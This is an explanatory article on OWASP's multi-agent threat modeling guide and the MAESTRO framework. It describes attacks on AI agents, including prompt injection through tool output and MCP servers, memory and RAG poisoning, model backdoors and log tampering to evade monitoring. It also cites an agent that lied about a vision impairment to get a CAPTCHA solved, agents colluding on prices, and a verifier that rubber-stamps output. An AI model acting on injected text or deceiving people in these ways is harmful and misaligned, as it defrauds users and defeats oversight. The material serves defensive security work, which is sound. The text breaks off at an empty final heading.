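# The OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide and the MAESTRO Framework

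## What is the guide, and what is it built from?

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* is a manual for finding security threats in software that combines several AI agents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released it on April 23, 2025. The guide joins two works from February of that year: OWASP's own numbered list of threats to AI agents, and MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a framework by the security specialist Ken Huang. An analyst using MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and looks for threats within and between them.

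Threat modeling is a structured search for what can go wrong in a system and what to do about it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the document that contains the threat list, takes four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. For an online shop, the team could answer the first question with a diagram of the browser, server, database and payment provider. For the second, it would list possible attacks, such as a customer altering the price in an order before sending it. For the third, it might have the server look up every price itself. For the fourth, it would go back over the list. OWASP recommends repeating the process as the system changes.

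Threat modeling methods differ mainly in how they help with the second question. A team without prompts tends to list the attacks it already knows, so most methods supply a checklist or a fixed order for examining the system's parts.

### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is software in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools, with some independence from its user. For example, an agent can search for flights, compare prices and book one, rather than just describe the flights as a chatbot would. OWASP attributes planning, memory and tool use to agents, and an attacker can target each of these. Language models also read instructions and data as one stream of text, so they can end up following a command hidden in a web page or an email. This is called prompt injection.

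A multi-agent system consists of several agents that communicate and coordinate towards shared or separate goals. A coordinating agent often splits up a job and hands the parts to specialist agents. In one of OWASP's examples, one agent plans software releases, another monitors performance and a third handles rollbacks. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, traces the development of such systems from consumer chatbots to company chatbots with access to internal data, then to single agents, and finally to agents that use other parties' tools and agents over the internet.

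Two technologies recur in these systems. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model access to stored documents. The software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores the lists in a vector database. It then finds the documents whose numbers are closest to those of a query and adds their text to the model's input. An attacker who can write to the document store can therefore influence the model's answers without altering the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic, standardizes how agents connect to tools. The agent acts as an MCP client, and an MCP server describes the tool and carries out requests. Agents rely on these descriptions to choose tools, so attackers can use misleading descriptions against them.

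An online playbook derived from the guide explains why several agents are harder to secure than one. According to its first chapter, MAESTRO's *Overview*, engineers struggle to trace what each agent contributed to a joint decision. Each agent may also hold its own keys and accounts, and an attacker who steals them can exploit the trust that other agents place in it. The chapter adds that the attack surface grows combinatorially with the number of components. Ten components can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, but this is a worst case because many of those pairs never exchange data in most designs.

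### Who made what

OWASP's work on language models began with a Top 10 list of risks in applications that use them. In March 2025, OWASP (2025) announced that this effort had become the GenAI Security Project and reported more than 600 contributing experts and nearly 8,000 active members. The project's Agentic Security Initiative launched in December 2024. At the time, OWASP (2024) planned to publish a threat model and a guide to securing agents by February 2025, with particular attention to long-term memory and the difficulty of scaling human oversight to many agents. John Sotiropoulos co-leads the initiative, and OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page names expert reviewers from Microsoft, Cisco, the Alan Turing Institute and the US standards agency NIST.

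MAESTRO came from outside OWASP. Huang (2025) set it out in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, posted on February 6, 2025, on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance. Huang heads the company DistributedApps.ai and co-chairs the association's AI safety working groups. The first edition of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) followed on February 17, and the guide combined the two about nine weeks later. Hacker Noob Tips' *Navigating the Labyrinth*, an anonymous summary of the guide, mistakenly attributes MAESTRO to OWASP.

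The guide covers real-world multi-agent systems because, according to OWASP, coordination between autonomous agents adds complexity and new points of attack. The derived playbook is intended for security engineers who may lack knowledge of AI and AI engineers who may lack security training. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) reported that NVIDIA's safety and security framework for agentic systems refers heavily to the guide.

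### The fifteen threats

OWASP arranges its taxonomy as six questions about a system, and answering yes to any of them makes a group of threats relevant. The table shows the fifteen threats the guide started from. The December 2025 edition of the taxonomy adds two more.

| Group | Question about the system | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviors; T8 repudiation and untraceability |
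| Memory | Does it rely on stored memory to decide? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucination attacks |
| Tools and privileges | Does it act through tools, commands or integrations? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected remote code execution and code attacks |
| Identity | Does the system authenticate users, tools or services? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation |
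| Human oversight | Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
| Multi-agent | Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

Attacks in the reasoning group target the agent's plan. In one OWASP scenario, a tool's output contains hidden instructions, and the agent mistakes them for part of its task and sends out sensitive data. Unlike most threats on the list, T7 needs no attacker. In OWASP's example, an agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

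Attacks on memory last longer. For example, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores it, and from then on the agent treats chartered flights as free. OWASP distinguishes this from data poisoning, an older problem in which someone corrupts a model's training data, because memory is corrupted while the system is running.

In OWASP's tool scenario, an attacker tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The agent has permission to reserve seats, so no access control fails, and a defender would have to notice that the quantity makes no sense. The identity scenario is similarly hard to detect. An attacker takes over an agent that sets up accounts for new employees and uses it to create fraudulent ones, which look like its normal work.

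Threats in the fifth group exploit people. For example, an attacker plants instructions in material that a business assistant reads, the assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant approves the payment. Fraud in the multi-agent group can succeed without human approval. A rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several low-privilege agents, each of which approves a fragment, and the transaction never reaches manual review.

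Most of these scenarios are hypothetical, and OWASP does not estimate how often each attack occurs, so the taxonomy helps a team notice threats more than rank them. The taxonomy is also deliberately narrow. For example, OWASP calls RAG a core mechanism of modern agents but leaves its weaknesses to the Top 10 list for language-model applications.

### Huang's case against the older methods

Huang built MAESTRO because he judged existing methods inadequate for agents. The most common is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone denies an action and nobody can prove they took it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, a February 2026 Cloud Security Alliance article, outlines the usual procedure, in which engineers break the system into components, mark the trust boundaries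 between them, and work through the threat classes at each boundary.

Huang reviews STRIDE and five other methods. PASTA takes the attacker's perspective and ranks threats by business impact. LINDDUN covers privacy, and OCTAVE covers risk to the whole organisation. Trike models who may do what to which asset, and VAST suits teams that automate their development work. Huang sees strengths in each method but finds that none gives enough guidance on threats specific to AI agents.

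Huang's first complaint concerns autonomy. Designers cannot list an agent's actions in advance, and its goal may differ from the one they intended, as with a corrupted stock-trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains. His second concerns attacks on machine learning itself. An attacker may corrupt training data, craft inputs that fool a model, such as stickers on a stop sign, or copy a valuable model by sending it many queries. His third is that the older methods are bad at handling interaction between agents. Trading agents might collude to manipulate prices, or agents that compete for resources might produce a harmful outcome that none of their owners wanted. He adds that opaque models make incidents hard to investigate, and that agents depend on outside models, libraries and datasets that may already be compromised.

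Huang calls STRIDE a solid foundation that is relatively easy to apply, and says teams can start from it if they add AI-specific categories or adapt the existing ones. He also accepts that it already covers data tampering and denial of service in agents. It covers more than he allows, since poisoning training data is a form of tampering and copying a model through its query interface is a form of information disclosure. At least five of OWASP's fifteen threats also fit easily into a STRIDE category: memory poisoning (tampering), privilege compromise (elevation of privilege), resource overload (denial of service), untraceability (repudiation) and identity spoofing (spoofing). For threats like these, STRIDE has the right category but gives engineers no guidance on where to look, such as checking an agent's long-term memory for tampering.

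Huang's argument is stronger for harms that involve no intruder. If two pricing agents end up keeping prices high, every message between them may be authentic and every action permitted. STRIDE's classes describe breaches of a security rule, and there may be no breach in this case. The same may be true when an agent uses deception to pursue its assigned goal.

The article does not test the competing methods on the same system. Huang shows that the older methods do not prompt an analyst to look for certain threats, but not that a competent analyst using them would miss those threats. MAESTRO also keeps much of the older methods it is meant to improve on. Its first principle is to extend the categories of STRIDE, PASTA and LINDDUN, and denial of service appears in at least four of its seven layers.

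### Why OWASP's taxonomy does not follow MAESTRO

OWASP largely agrees with Huang about the older methods. In *Agentic AI*, OWASP describes STRIDE and PASTA as rooted in traditional vulnerabilities and calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE for agents. But it declines to use MAESTRO or any other methodology for the taxonomy.

The taxonomy gives two reasons for not prescribing a methodology. Methodologies "can impose cognitive barriers" that deter newcomers from learning about emerging threats, and MAESTRO also covers traditional machine-learning and application threats, whereas OWASP wanted a document about agentic ones. The taxonomy therefore explains each threat using a simple reference architecture, a diagram of the application and its models, tools and memory. It advises practitioners to choose whatever methodology suits their organisation and to take note of what MAESTRO adds.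 The December 2025 edition, published months after the guide, keeps this passage, so OWASP still prescribes no method in the taxonomy while using MAESTRO in the guide.

Both reasons make sense for a reference list, but the resulting list gives too little help to a team protecting a working system. An attacker may enter through a vector database or a badly configured server, and the team cannot ignore those just because they are not specific to agents. A list of separate threats also does not show how one fault leads to another. For example, a false entry in a document store can become a false rule in an agent's reasoning and then lead to an improper payment.

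The guide supplies that help by keeping OWASP's taxonomy as its vocabulary and using MAESTRO's layers to organise the search for threats. The derived playbook describes this arrangement as complementing the taxonomy without replacing it. Threats that the original fifteen do not cover are numbered from T16 upward. OWASP demonstrates the approach on an expense-claims agent, the ElizaOS framework for blockchain agents, and MCP, the three systems summarised in MAESTRO's *Case Studies*.

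OWASP's worry about newcomers also applies to the guide, since its readers have to learn seven layers on top of fifteen threats. The playbook describes MAESTRO as likely "overkill" for a stateless call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

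## How does the method work, step by step?

An analyst using MAESTRO looks for threats in each of the seven layers in turn, then in the links between them, using four properties of agents as additional cues. Suppose an online shop handles refunds with three agents. An intake agent reads customers' requests, a checking agent compares them with the refund policy and the delivery records, and a payment agent sends the money.

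### The seven layers

Huang numbers the layers from the model at the bottom to the agents' surroundings at the top. Each layer hides its workings from the ones above it, so a developer can connect an agent to a database without knowing how the database stores records. The table applies one typical threat from each of Huang's lists to the refund system.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Example of a threat |
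|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The language model or other AI model that drives the agents | A backdoor in the model makes it approve any request that contains a secret phrase |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores and RAG pipelines | An attacker adds a false refund rule to the policy documents, and the checking agent retrieves it |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents, and the logic that controls the order of their steps | A library in the toolkit contains malicious code, which runs with the payment agent's access |
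| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers, networks and the systems that start and manage programs on them | An attacker alters the script that sets up new servers, so each one starts out insecure |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs, monitoring and the screens where people review agents' decisions | An attacker feeds false data to the monitoring system, and staff see normal refunds during a theft |
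| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls, policy enforcement and legal requirements | An attacker corrupts the data of a fraud-detection agent, and it stops flagging false claims |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Dealings with users, outside services and other agents | A malicious agent poses as the courier's agent and confirms that a parcel never arrived |

The security and compliance layer applies to all six other layers, since one access rule may have to cover the document store, the servers and the logs. Huang describes the layer broadly, but all seven threats he lists for it concern AI agents that companies use as security tools. The guide's version is more general. According to Hacker Noob Tips, the guide's layer covers access controls, policy enforcement and regulation, while human review of agents' actions belongs to the evaluation and observability layer.

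The boundaries between layers are loose. Huang lists manipulation of an agent's goals under the agent ecosystem. Elevate, a consultancy, puts it under the foundation model in *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, its summary of the guide. The derived playbook from the Agentic Threat Modeling project puts it under agent frameworks, in the chapter *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*. Each choice is defensible, because the attack can arrive from outside, act on the model and change the plan that the framework carries out. An analyst who examines every layer should find the threat anyway, but two teams can't compare their results layer by layer unless they sort threats the same way.

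Huang lists thirteen threats for the agent ecosystem and six or seven for each of the other layers. The lists also overlap. Data poisoning and model theft appear under both the foundation model and data operations, so a team needs to remove duplicates before it counts or ranks the threats.

### Four factors that make threats worse

The guide names four properties of agents that amplify threats: non-determinism, autonomy, agent identity management, and communication between agents. Under the playbook's process, the analyst considers all four in each of the seven layers, which makes 28 combinations.

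Non-determinism means that a language model can give different answers to the same input. A successful test gives less assurance than it would for ordinary software, and an attacker can keep trying. If the checking agent wrongly approves a false claim one time in twenty, a customer who submits it twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one approval, assuming that the attempts are independent and nothing blocks repeats. A compromised agent's harmful decisions can also pass for normal variation in the model's output, as Agentic Threat Modeling notes.

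Autonomy removes the step where a person might catch a mistake. If an assistant drafts refunds for an employee to approve, the employee can reject a bad draft, but an autonomous payment agent with the same fault sends the money and may repeat the error many times before anyone looks. Hacker Noob Tips gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and keeps submitting blockchain transactions, each of which costs money.

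Identity management becomes harder because agents' accounts often have broader permissions than the people they serve, which creates what OWASP calls a "confused deputy" problem. An agent that can query a whole database may do so for a customer who has no right to the records, because it checks its own permissions and not the customer's. An attacker can exploit this by phrasing a request that the agent accepts, without stealing a password. OWASP adds that machine accounts may lack the session-based oversight of human logins, which makes misuse of their keys more likely.

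A fault in one agent can spread to others through their communication. An attacker can intercept a message, change it or send a false one, and the receiving agent may store the content in memory and rely on it later. The playbook's MAESTRO overview points out that agents cannot use the social cues that might help a person spot an impostor. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. For example, if the checking agent and the intake agent write to the same document store, an attacker who controls one can mislead the other through the documents.

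An analyst can use the factors to decide where to look harder, but they do not measure how much worse a threat becomes. That depends heavily on the system's design. For example, a fixed limit in the payment software, outside the model's control, would cap the loss from a bad refund whether the cause was random variation or an attack.

### Threats that cross layers

Searching each layer separately can miss an attack that looks minor in each of them. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure that runs containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs to run. The attacker gains access to a running agent and writes malicious data to its data store. When developers use that data in the next model update, it corrupts the model. The attack has then moved from deployment infrastructure to data operations to the foundation model.

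Engineers might repair the container, conclude that the incident is over, and train the next model on the poisoned data a month later. A team that had modeled the whole chain would know to check the data store too.

The final link depends on whether the operator trains the model. A company that rents a model and never trains it cannot corrupt the model in this way. The false data may still reach its agents through RAG and cause harm, but the attack is easier to reverse because the company can delete the documents, whereas removing what a model has learned may require retraining.

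Huang describes five kinds of cross-layer threat. In a supply-chain attack, a compromised component such as a code library affects the layers that use it. In lateral movement, an intruder moves from one part of a system to another, as in the container example. In privilege escalation, an attacker or agent gains unauthorized permissions in one layer and uses them in another. Data leakage exposes one layer's sensitive data through another, for instance when customer records end up in a log. In a goal misalignment cascade, one agent's goal becomes misaligned, perhaps because of poisoned data, and the misalignment spreads as other agents act on its output.

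The guide adds cascading trust failure, which Hacker Noob Tips describes as the compromise of one agent setting off a chain reaction of lost trust among connected agents. In the refund system, an attacker might take over the checking agent. The payment agent would then issue fraudulent refunds because the checking agent's approvals carry valid credentials. When staff discover the attack, they can no longer rely on any refund the checking agent approved, or on any other agent that used its findings. The shop may have to stop all refunds until someone has reviewed them.

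This concept covers trust that breaks down after a compromise. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, argue that the concept only partly covers agents that support each other too readily. In their example, a verifying agent always accepts another agent's output because this keeps the success rate high. The check becomes worthless even though nobody has attacked either agent and the trust between them is intact.

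Cross-layer analysis is also hard to do exhaustively. Seven layers form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and an attack can move through the layers in a group in different orders. The playbook narrows the search to seven patterns. In one, an attacker manipulates logs, which lets fraud evade the security controls and go unnoticed. Another combines too many requests for human review with people's tendency to trust an agent's recommendation. These patterns make the work manageable, but an analyst who relies on them alone will miss attacks that don't resemble them.

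### The six steps

Huang describes the procedure in six steps, with no more than a few sentences on each. The playbook expands it into ten phases and gives more detail on what the analyst needs and should produce.

The team first decomposes the system by assigning each part to a layer, using information such as architecture diagrams and a list of components. It also records each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions. The rest of the analysis depends on this map, so the team won't examine any component it forgets to include. Some components belong to more than one layer. The playbook assigns MCP servers to agent frameworks, but a server run by another company is also an outside service and therefore part of the agent ecosystem.

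The analyst then uses the map and the threat list for each layer to write a list of threats specific to the system. For the refund agents, "compromised RAG pipeline" might become "a supplier with access to the policy folder adds a rule that waives the return deadline". The analyst has to decide which threats apply and how an attacker would carry them out. To help with this, the team following the playbook considers possible attackers beforehand, including criminals, insiders and already subverted agents.

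Cross-layer identification uses those single-layer threats and the connections between components to build attack chains like Huang's container example. This step probably requires more judgment than any other, because the analyst has to know how one component's failure would affect the next, and even a long checklist can't replace that knowledge. For example, the engineer who maintains the document store may not know that developers also use it for training.

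In the risk assessment step, the analyst rates each threat's likelihood and impact, then ranks the threats. Huang tells analysts to use a risk matrix, a grid that combines the two ratings, but his article does not include one. The playbook defines four levels for each rating. Teams can often estimate impact. For example, the shop knows how much money its payment agent can send. Likelihood is harder to estimate because new kinds of attack have little history, so two competent teams may rank the same threats differently.

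In mitigation planning, the team chooses countermeasures for the ranked threats. Huang recommends controls for individual layers, controls that span layers, such as system-wide monitoring, and measures specific to AI, including red teaming (simulating attacks) and formal verification (using mathematical methods to check an agent's behavior). Red teaming is a familiar practice, but formally verifying a language-model agent's goals is far more difficult. The playbook is stricter and requires at least one control to prevent each high or critical threat and one to detect it. Its MAESTRO case studies also warn against preventive controls that depend on the model following instructions. A prompt telling the model not to pay more than $100 has this weakness, but a limit in the payment software applies whatever the model does. The team still has to decide how much cost and inconvenience a given reduction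 in risk is worth.

In the last step, the team implements the plan, monitors the system for new threats and updates the threat model as the system changes. Huang does not specify which changes require a new analysis, so the team must decide whether, for example, a new version of the language model counts. His steps also lack a clear check that the team carried out the plan. The playbook fills this gap by having engineers look for each planned control in the source code and by assigning an owner to every risk the organization accepts.

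### Extended threats and their conflicting numbers

Agentic Threat Modeling calls the threats beyond OWASP's original fifteen "extended threats" and numbers them T16 to T47. The numbering is confusing because the same number can mean different things in different documents.

The most serious conflict is with OWASP's own taxonomy. Its December 2025 edition uses T16 for protocol abuse and T17 for supply-chain compromise. Material based on the guide uses T16 for model inconsistency, where a model treats matching cases differently, and T17 for semantic drift, where a vector database still holds old information after the facts have changed. A security report that mentions only "T17" could therefore refer to a tampered software library or an outdated refund policy, which need different fixes.

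The summaries also disagree with each other. The table compares the playbook with Elevate's article and a post on ogwilliam-blog.

| Number | OWASP taxonomy, December 2025 | MAESTRO playbook | Elevate | ogwilliam-blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T16 | Protocol abuse | Model inconsistency | Model inconsistency | Not listed |
| T17 | Supply-chain compromise | Semantic drift | Semantic drift | Semantic drift |
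| T22 | Not in use | Service account exposure | Service account exposure | Selective log manipulation |
| T23 | Not in use | Selective log manipulation | Selective log manipulation | Not listed |
| T26 | Not in use | Reserved | Not listed | Model instability |

It is also unclear who assigned the extended numbers. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Threat Taxonomy* labels T16 to T47 as the playbook's own identifiers and says they are not part of OWASP's official taxonomy. However, the playbook's case studies present many of the same threats as findings from the guide's three examples. The other two summaries also attribute their numbered threats to OWASP's guide, and these threats mostly match the playbook's. The blog post includes a T26 that the playbook lacks, so at least that entry must have come from another source. The most likely explanation is that most of the numbers come from the guide and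 that the playbook's label is meant to stop readers from mistaking them for official taxonomy entries.

By the same reasoning, the playbook may have left out an entry in the gap at T26 and T27. It describes those numbers as reserved for emerging threats, but the blog post's T26 concerns erratic behavior by agents that deal with blockchains, which fits the guide's ElizaOS example.

The disagreement over T22 seems to come from a mistake in the blog post. Elevate lists an inconsistent workflow state as T21, service account exposure as T22, and selective log manipulation as T23. The post omits the workflow threat and numbers the other two T21 and T22. It has no T23, and its T24 matches the other summaries. Elevate puts the guide's total at 25 threats. That count may cover only the expense-claims example, since the later numbers in the playbook belong mainly to ElizaOS and MCP.

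Teams can avoid most of these problems by recording a threat's name and source along with its number. "T17, semantic drift, from the multi-agent guide" is clear even to a reader who knows only the newer taxonomy.

### MAESTRO v2

The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026), a new version of the framework the guide is based on, for open peer review on June 22, 2026. It has ten layers instead of seven and groups them into three operational domains, in line with the alliance's reference architecture for AI agents. It focuses on what the alliance calls agency risk, the risk that a compromised agent can act like a malicious insider, with valid credentials and at machine speed.

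Version 2 also has cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management, which together enforce a central system of trust controls. In the guide, only the security and compliance layer cuts across the others. Monitoring has its own ordinary layer, and identity management is one of the four amplifying factors. A team that moves to version 2 will therefore have to reclassify many of its existing threats, as well as look for new ones.

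The alliance lists version 2 as open for peer review. OWASP offers the multi-agent guide only as version 1.0, which uses the original seven layers.

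## What does the guide find in its three example systems?

The playbook's MAESTRO case studies describe plausible threat scenarios for the expense-claims agent, ElizaOS and MCP, based on common system designs and known attack patterns. The scenarios illustrate what an analyst might find, but because they are not incidents or test results, they don't show how often such attacks happen.

### The expense-claims agent

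An employee submits a claim with a receipt. The agent's language model reads both, searches a vector database for the relevant spending rules, and decides whether the claim complies. The agent can then use a tool that approves the claim and triggers payment. A human reviewer spot-checks decisions, but the agent can pay claims below a set amount without waiting for approval.

The table assigns these parts to MAESTRO's layers. The threats come from the playbook and Elevate, and the controls come from MAESTRO's *Mitigation Catalog*, another chapter of the playbook.

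| Layer | Part of the system | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The model that reads claims and applies the rules | T16: the model approves a receipt once and flags the same receipt the next time | Use settings that reduce randomness |
| 2. Data operations | Policy documents and their vector database | T17: the database still contains an old policy | Re-index the documents whenever the policy changes |
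| 3. Agent frameworks | The workflow and the approval tool | T19: the agent skips validation and goes straight to approval | Make the software enforce the order of steps |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers, and the agent's account on the finance system | T22: a developer leaves the account's credentials in a code repository | Store credentials in a secrets manager and scan code for leaks |
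| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and the reviewer's screen | T23: an attacker deletes only the log entries for fraudulent claims | Link the entries so that deletions show |
| 6. Security and compliance | The engine that applies each employee's spending limit | T24: a fault gives a new employee too high a limit | Compare live settings with the approved ones and restore them |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Employees, finance staff and outside payment services | T25: an attacker disrupts the payment service and claims pile up | Arrange a backup service |

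MAESTRO's *Quickstart* splits human review across two layers, with review screens in layer 5 and the finance staff who approve payments in layer 7. An analyst should consider both, since a screen can show misleading information and a tired reviewer can approve a claim without reading it.

According to the playbook, the most dangerous finding is a chain through the first three layers. In MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, the model generates a false rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt and cites a section of the company's policy as the source. The real policy requires receipts for expenses above $25. The agent saves the false rule in its working memory, which feeds back into the document search. When an employee later submits a $950 claim without a receipt, the search returns the false rule because its meaning is close to that of the query. The agent then approves the claim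 and triggers payment.

The case studies also describe a version in which the search returns text that only appears to support the invented rule. This could be a genuine passage that waives receipts for travel allowances. Allowing only the finance department to add text to the policy database would keep out the agent's inventions, but the search could still return a misleading genuine passage. A check in ordinary code that rejects any claim above $25 without a receipt would stop both versions.

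Testing may miss the problem. The playbook suggests that a model might state the correct rule 99 times and the invented one once. At that rate, a team that tests 50 claims has about a 60% chance of seeing no error, assuming the results are independent. The error becomes much more frequent once the agent has saved the invented rule, because it can retrieve that rule when it processes later claims.

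According to the playbook, no single-layer review would find the whole chain, although a review of the model alone might recommend validating its output, and good validation would block the payment. The main benefit of cross-layer analysis here is that the team also learns to remove the false rule from memory.

Outdated embeddings, the stored numbers that represent the policy's meaning, cause similar errors even when the agent invents nothing. In Elevate's example, a company stops reimbursing alcohol but doesn't update its database, so the agent keeps approving alcohol claims. Automatic re-indexing solves this if it also deletes the old version, since the search could otherwise return either version.

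Employees can also exploit the search deliberately, which the playbook calls RAG manipulation (T18). Elevate describes a claim for an overpriced "business development lunch", worded like earlier claims for extravagant meals that the company approved by mistake. The agent treats those approvals as precedents. The playbook recommends sanitizing search queries, but this claim's wording is normal, so removing the mistaken approvals from the database would probably help more.

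Inconsistent decisions on identical claims are unfair to employees and give dishonest employees a reason to resubmit rejected claims. The playbook recommends lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A lower temperature makes decisions more repeatable but not more accurate, so a model that misreads a rule may misread it every time. A separate check for duplicate receipts would catch the resubmissions.

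Selective log deletion is harder to notice than the loss of a whole log. An attacker who gets a fraudulent claim approved deletes only the entry for that claim, and the remaining records look normal. The playbook's control adds a hash to each entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry's contents. If an entry is deleted, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the hashes, so the company should keep a copy of the log where the agent can't change it. The company can also compare the log with the payment system's records to look for payments without a logged approval.

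### Scoring two of the threats

Teams often rank threats by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The table illustrates this with assumed values for an imaginary company. Outdated policies are likely because the company's rules change often, but each error costs little. Log deletion requires an intruder, but it could hide a large fraud.

| Assumption | Outdated policy | Selective log deletion | Higher priority |
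|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Log deletion |
| The old policy allowed much larger claims | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Outdated policy |
| The company moves its logs to storage that the agent can't change | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Outdated policy |

Changing one rating by one point reverses the order. Multiplying the ratings also treats a threat rated 4 as twice as likely as one rated 2, although the ratings only rank threats. A team should therefore record the reasons for its ratings and not read much into small differences.

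MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology* sets out the playbook's four-level grid, in which a likely threat of medium severity and a possible threat of high severity both count as high risk. The two expense threats could therefore tie. The playbook breaks ties by how easily an attacker can reach the component, which doesn't help with an outdated policy because there is no attacker. It also halves a threat's numerical score when a control is partly in place and reduces it to zero when the control is complete, with the caveat that some risk may remain.

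The playbook takes these scales from software for MAESTRO, not from the guide. Neither Elevate nor Hacker Noob Tips mentions a scale in its summary of the guide. The guide probably doesn't supply one, so teams will have to choose their own.

### ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that can trade cryptocurrency, post on social media and analyze data. The project's paper, *Eliza* (2025), describes plugins for tasks such as generating images, executing trades, sending bulk payments and managing wallets. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that ElizaOS bots control more than $25 million in assets.

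These agents trade on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. A secret number called a private key authorizes payments from a wallet, and anyone who copies the key can spend the money from another computer.

In the guide's example, a malicious plugin steals an agent's keys and an attacker empties the agent's wallet (T29 and T34). Patlan and colleagues explain that ElizaOS keeps keys away from the language model and lets plugins carry out the tasks that need them. This prevents the model from leaking the keys but offers little protection if a plugin is malicious.

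Hiding the key also doesn't stop the model from misusing the wallet. Patlan and colleagues used a social media message to make an ElizaOS agent send them a small amount of real cryptocurrency. They blocked this simple attack by instructing the model to distrust outside text, but the defense failed when the agent's stored memory contained false information. Their test supports the playbook's advice to enforce payment limits outside the model.

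Keys can also leak through ordinary programming mistakes. In a December 2025 summary of its developers' discussions, elizaOS (2025) attributed a vulnerability to software that stored settings unencrypted and exposed private keys. A standard review of secret storage could have found this flaw, even if the reviewer knew nothing about agents. The playbook's mitigation catalog has no control specifically for wallet-key theft, but its general advice on verifying plugins and storing credentials securely applies.

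A runaway agent (T32) is stuck in a transaction loop, perhaps because it missed a trade's confirmation and keeps placing the same order. If it tries every ten seconds and pays a 50-cent fee each time, the fees alone reach $4,320 a day. The playbook recommends a circuit breaker, a control that stops the agent when it exceeds a limit on spending, errors or the number of actions.

Prevention is especially important here because blockchain payments are irreversible. A company that overpays an expense claim can ask the employee to return the money, but a trader usually has no bank that can cancel a transfer to a thief. A hard limit caps how much can be lost before anyone notices the problem. But it may also block legitimate trades, and Patlan and colleagues note that an agent that cannot send funds would be much less useful to traders.

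A limit in the agent's software can stop a runaway loop, but a thief with the private key can bypass that software. To stop the thief, the wallet itself would have to enforce the limit, for instance by requiring a second key for large payments. Owners can also give the agent a wallet that holds only a small part of their money.

The playbook describes "emergent collusion" (T38), in which agents cause harm together without any agreement between them. For example, if a token's price falls slightly and several agents sell, their sales could push the price down further, causing other agents to sell until the price crashes. Individual spending limits may not prevent this, because a hundred agents with a $1,000 limit each could still sell $100,000 worth of a thinly traded token within seconds.

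The playbook lists only one control for this threat, monitoring traffic between agents, and describes it as detection only. Monitoring could still miss the threat, because the agents affect each other through the market price and don't need to exchange messages. The owner of a single agent also can't pause trading, as an exchange could.

### MCP

The MCP example concerns a standard for connecting agents to tools, so it applies to many applications. The possible harm depends on what a server can do. An intruder who gets into a weather service may learn little, while one who gets into a server with access to company files could steal or delete them.

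Either the client or the server can be an impostor. If a server doesn't check who is connecting, an attacker can pose as a legitimate client and use the server's tools with its permissions (T40). A rogue server (T47) imitates a legitimate one to give agents false data or capture sensitive information. The playbook recommends mutual authentication, in which both sides prove their identity, and a registry of approved servers.

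These controls are less useful if an approved server later becomes malicious. Agentic Threat Modeling lists this possibility outside its numbered threats. A server gains trust, then changes its tool descriptions to influence how the model uses the tools. A client could reduce the danger by saving the approved descriptions and requiring new approval whenever they change.

Mismatched schemas (T41) can cause harm without an attacker. A schema describes the inputs that a tool accepts. If a client sends a payment tool the number 5000, meaning cents, and the server reads it as dollars, a $50 payment becomes a $5,000 payment. The playbook recommends strict schema validation, but 5000 is valid under both interpretations, so the schema would also have to specify the currency unit.

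Clients that share a server can interfere with each other (T42). For example, one agent might switch the server to a test database just before another agent saves a real order, and the order would go into the test database. The mitigation catalog also lists schema validation for this threat, but that wouldn't catch the problem because both requests are correctly formed. Giving each client a separate session or server would address the cause.

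The playbook advises teams to treat every MCP server as a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between components with different levels of trust. Another company may run the server, and the server's responses can contain prompt injections. A malicious weather server could return text that tells an agent to email private files through a different server. Because the request would come from a legitimate client, the email server might have no reason to refuse it. A team therefore needs to check each server's responses and restrict what the agent may do with them, even if it trusts every other server.

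### How much do the examples show about multi-agent systems?

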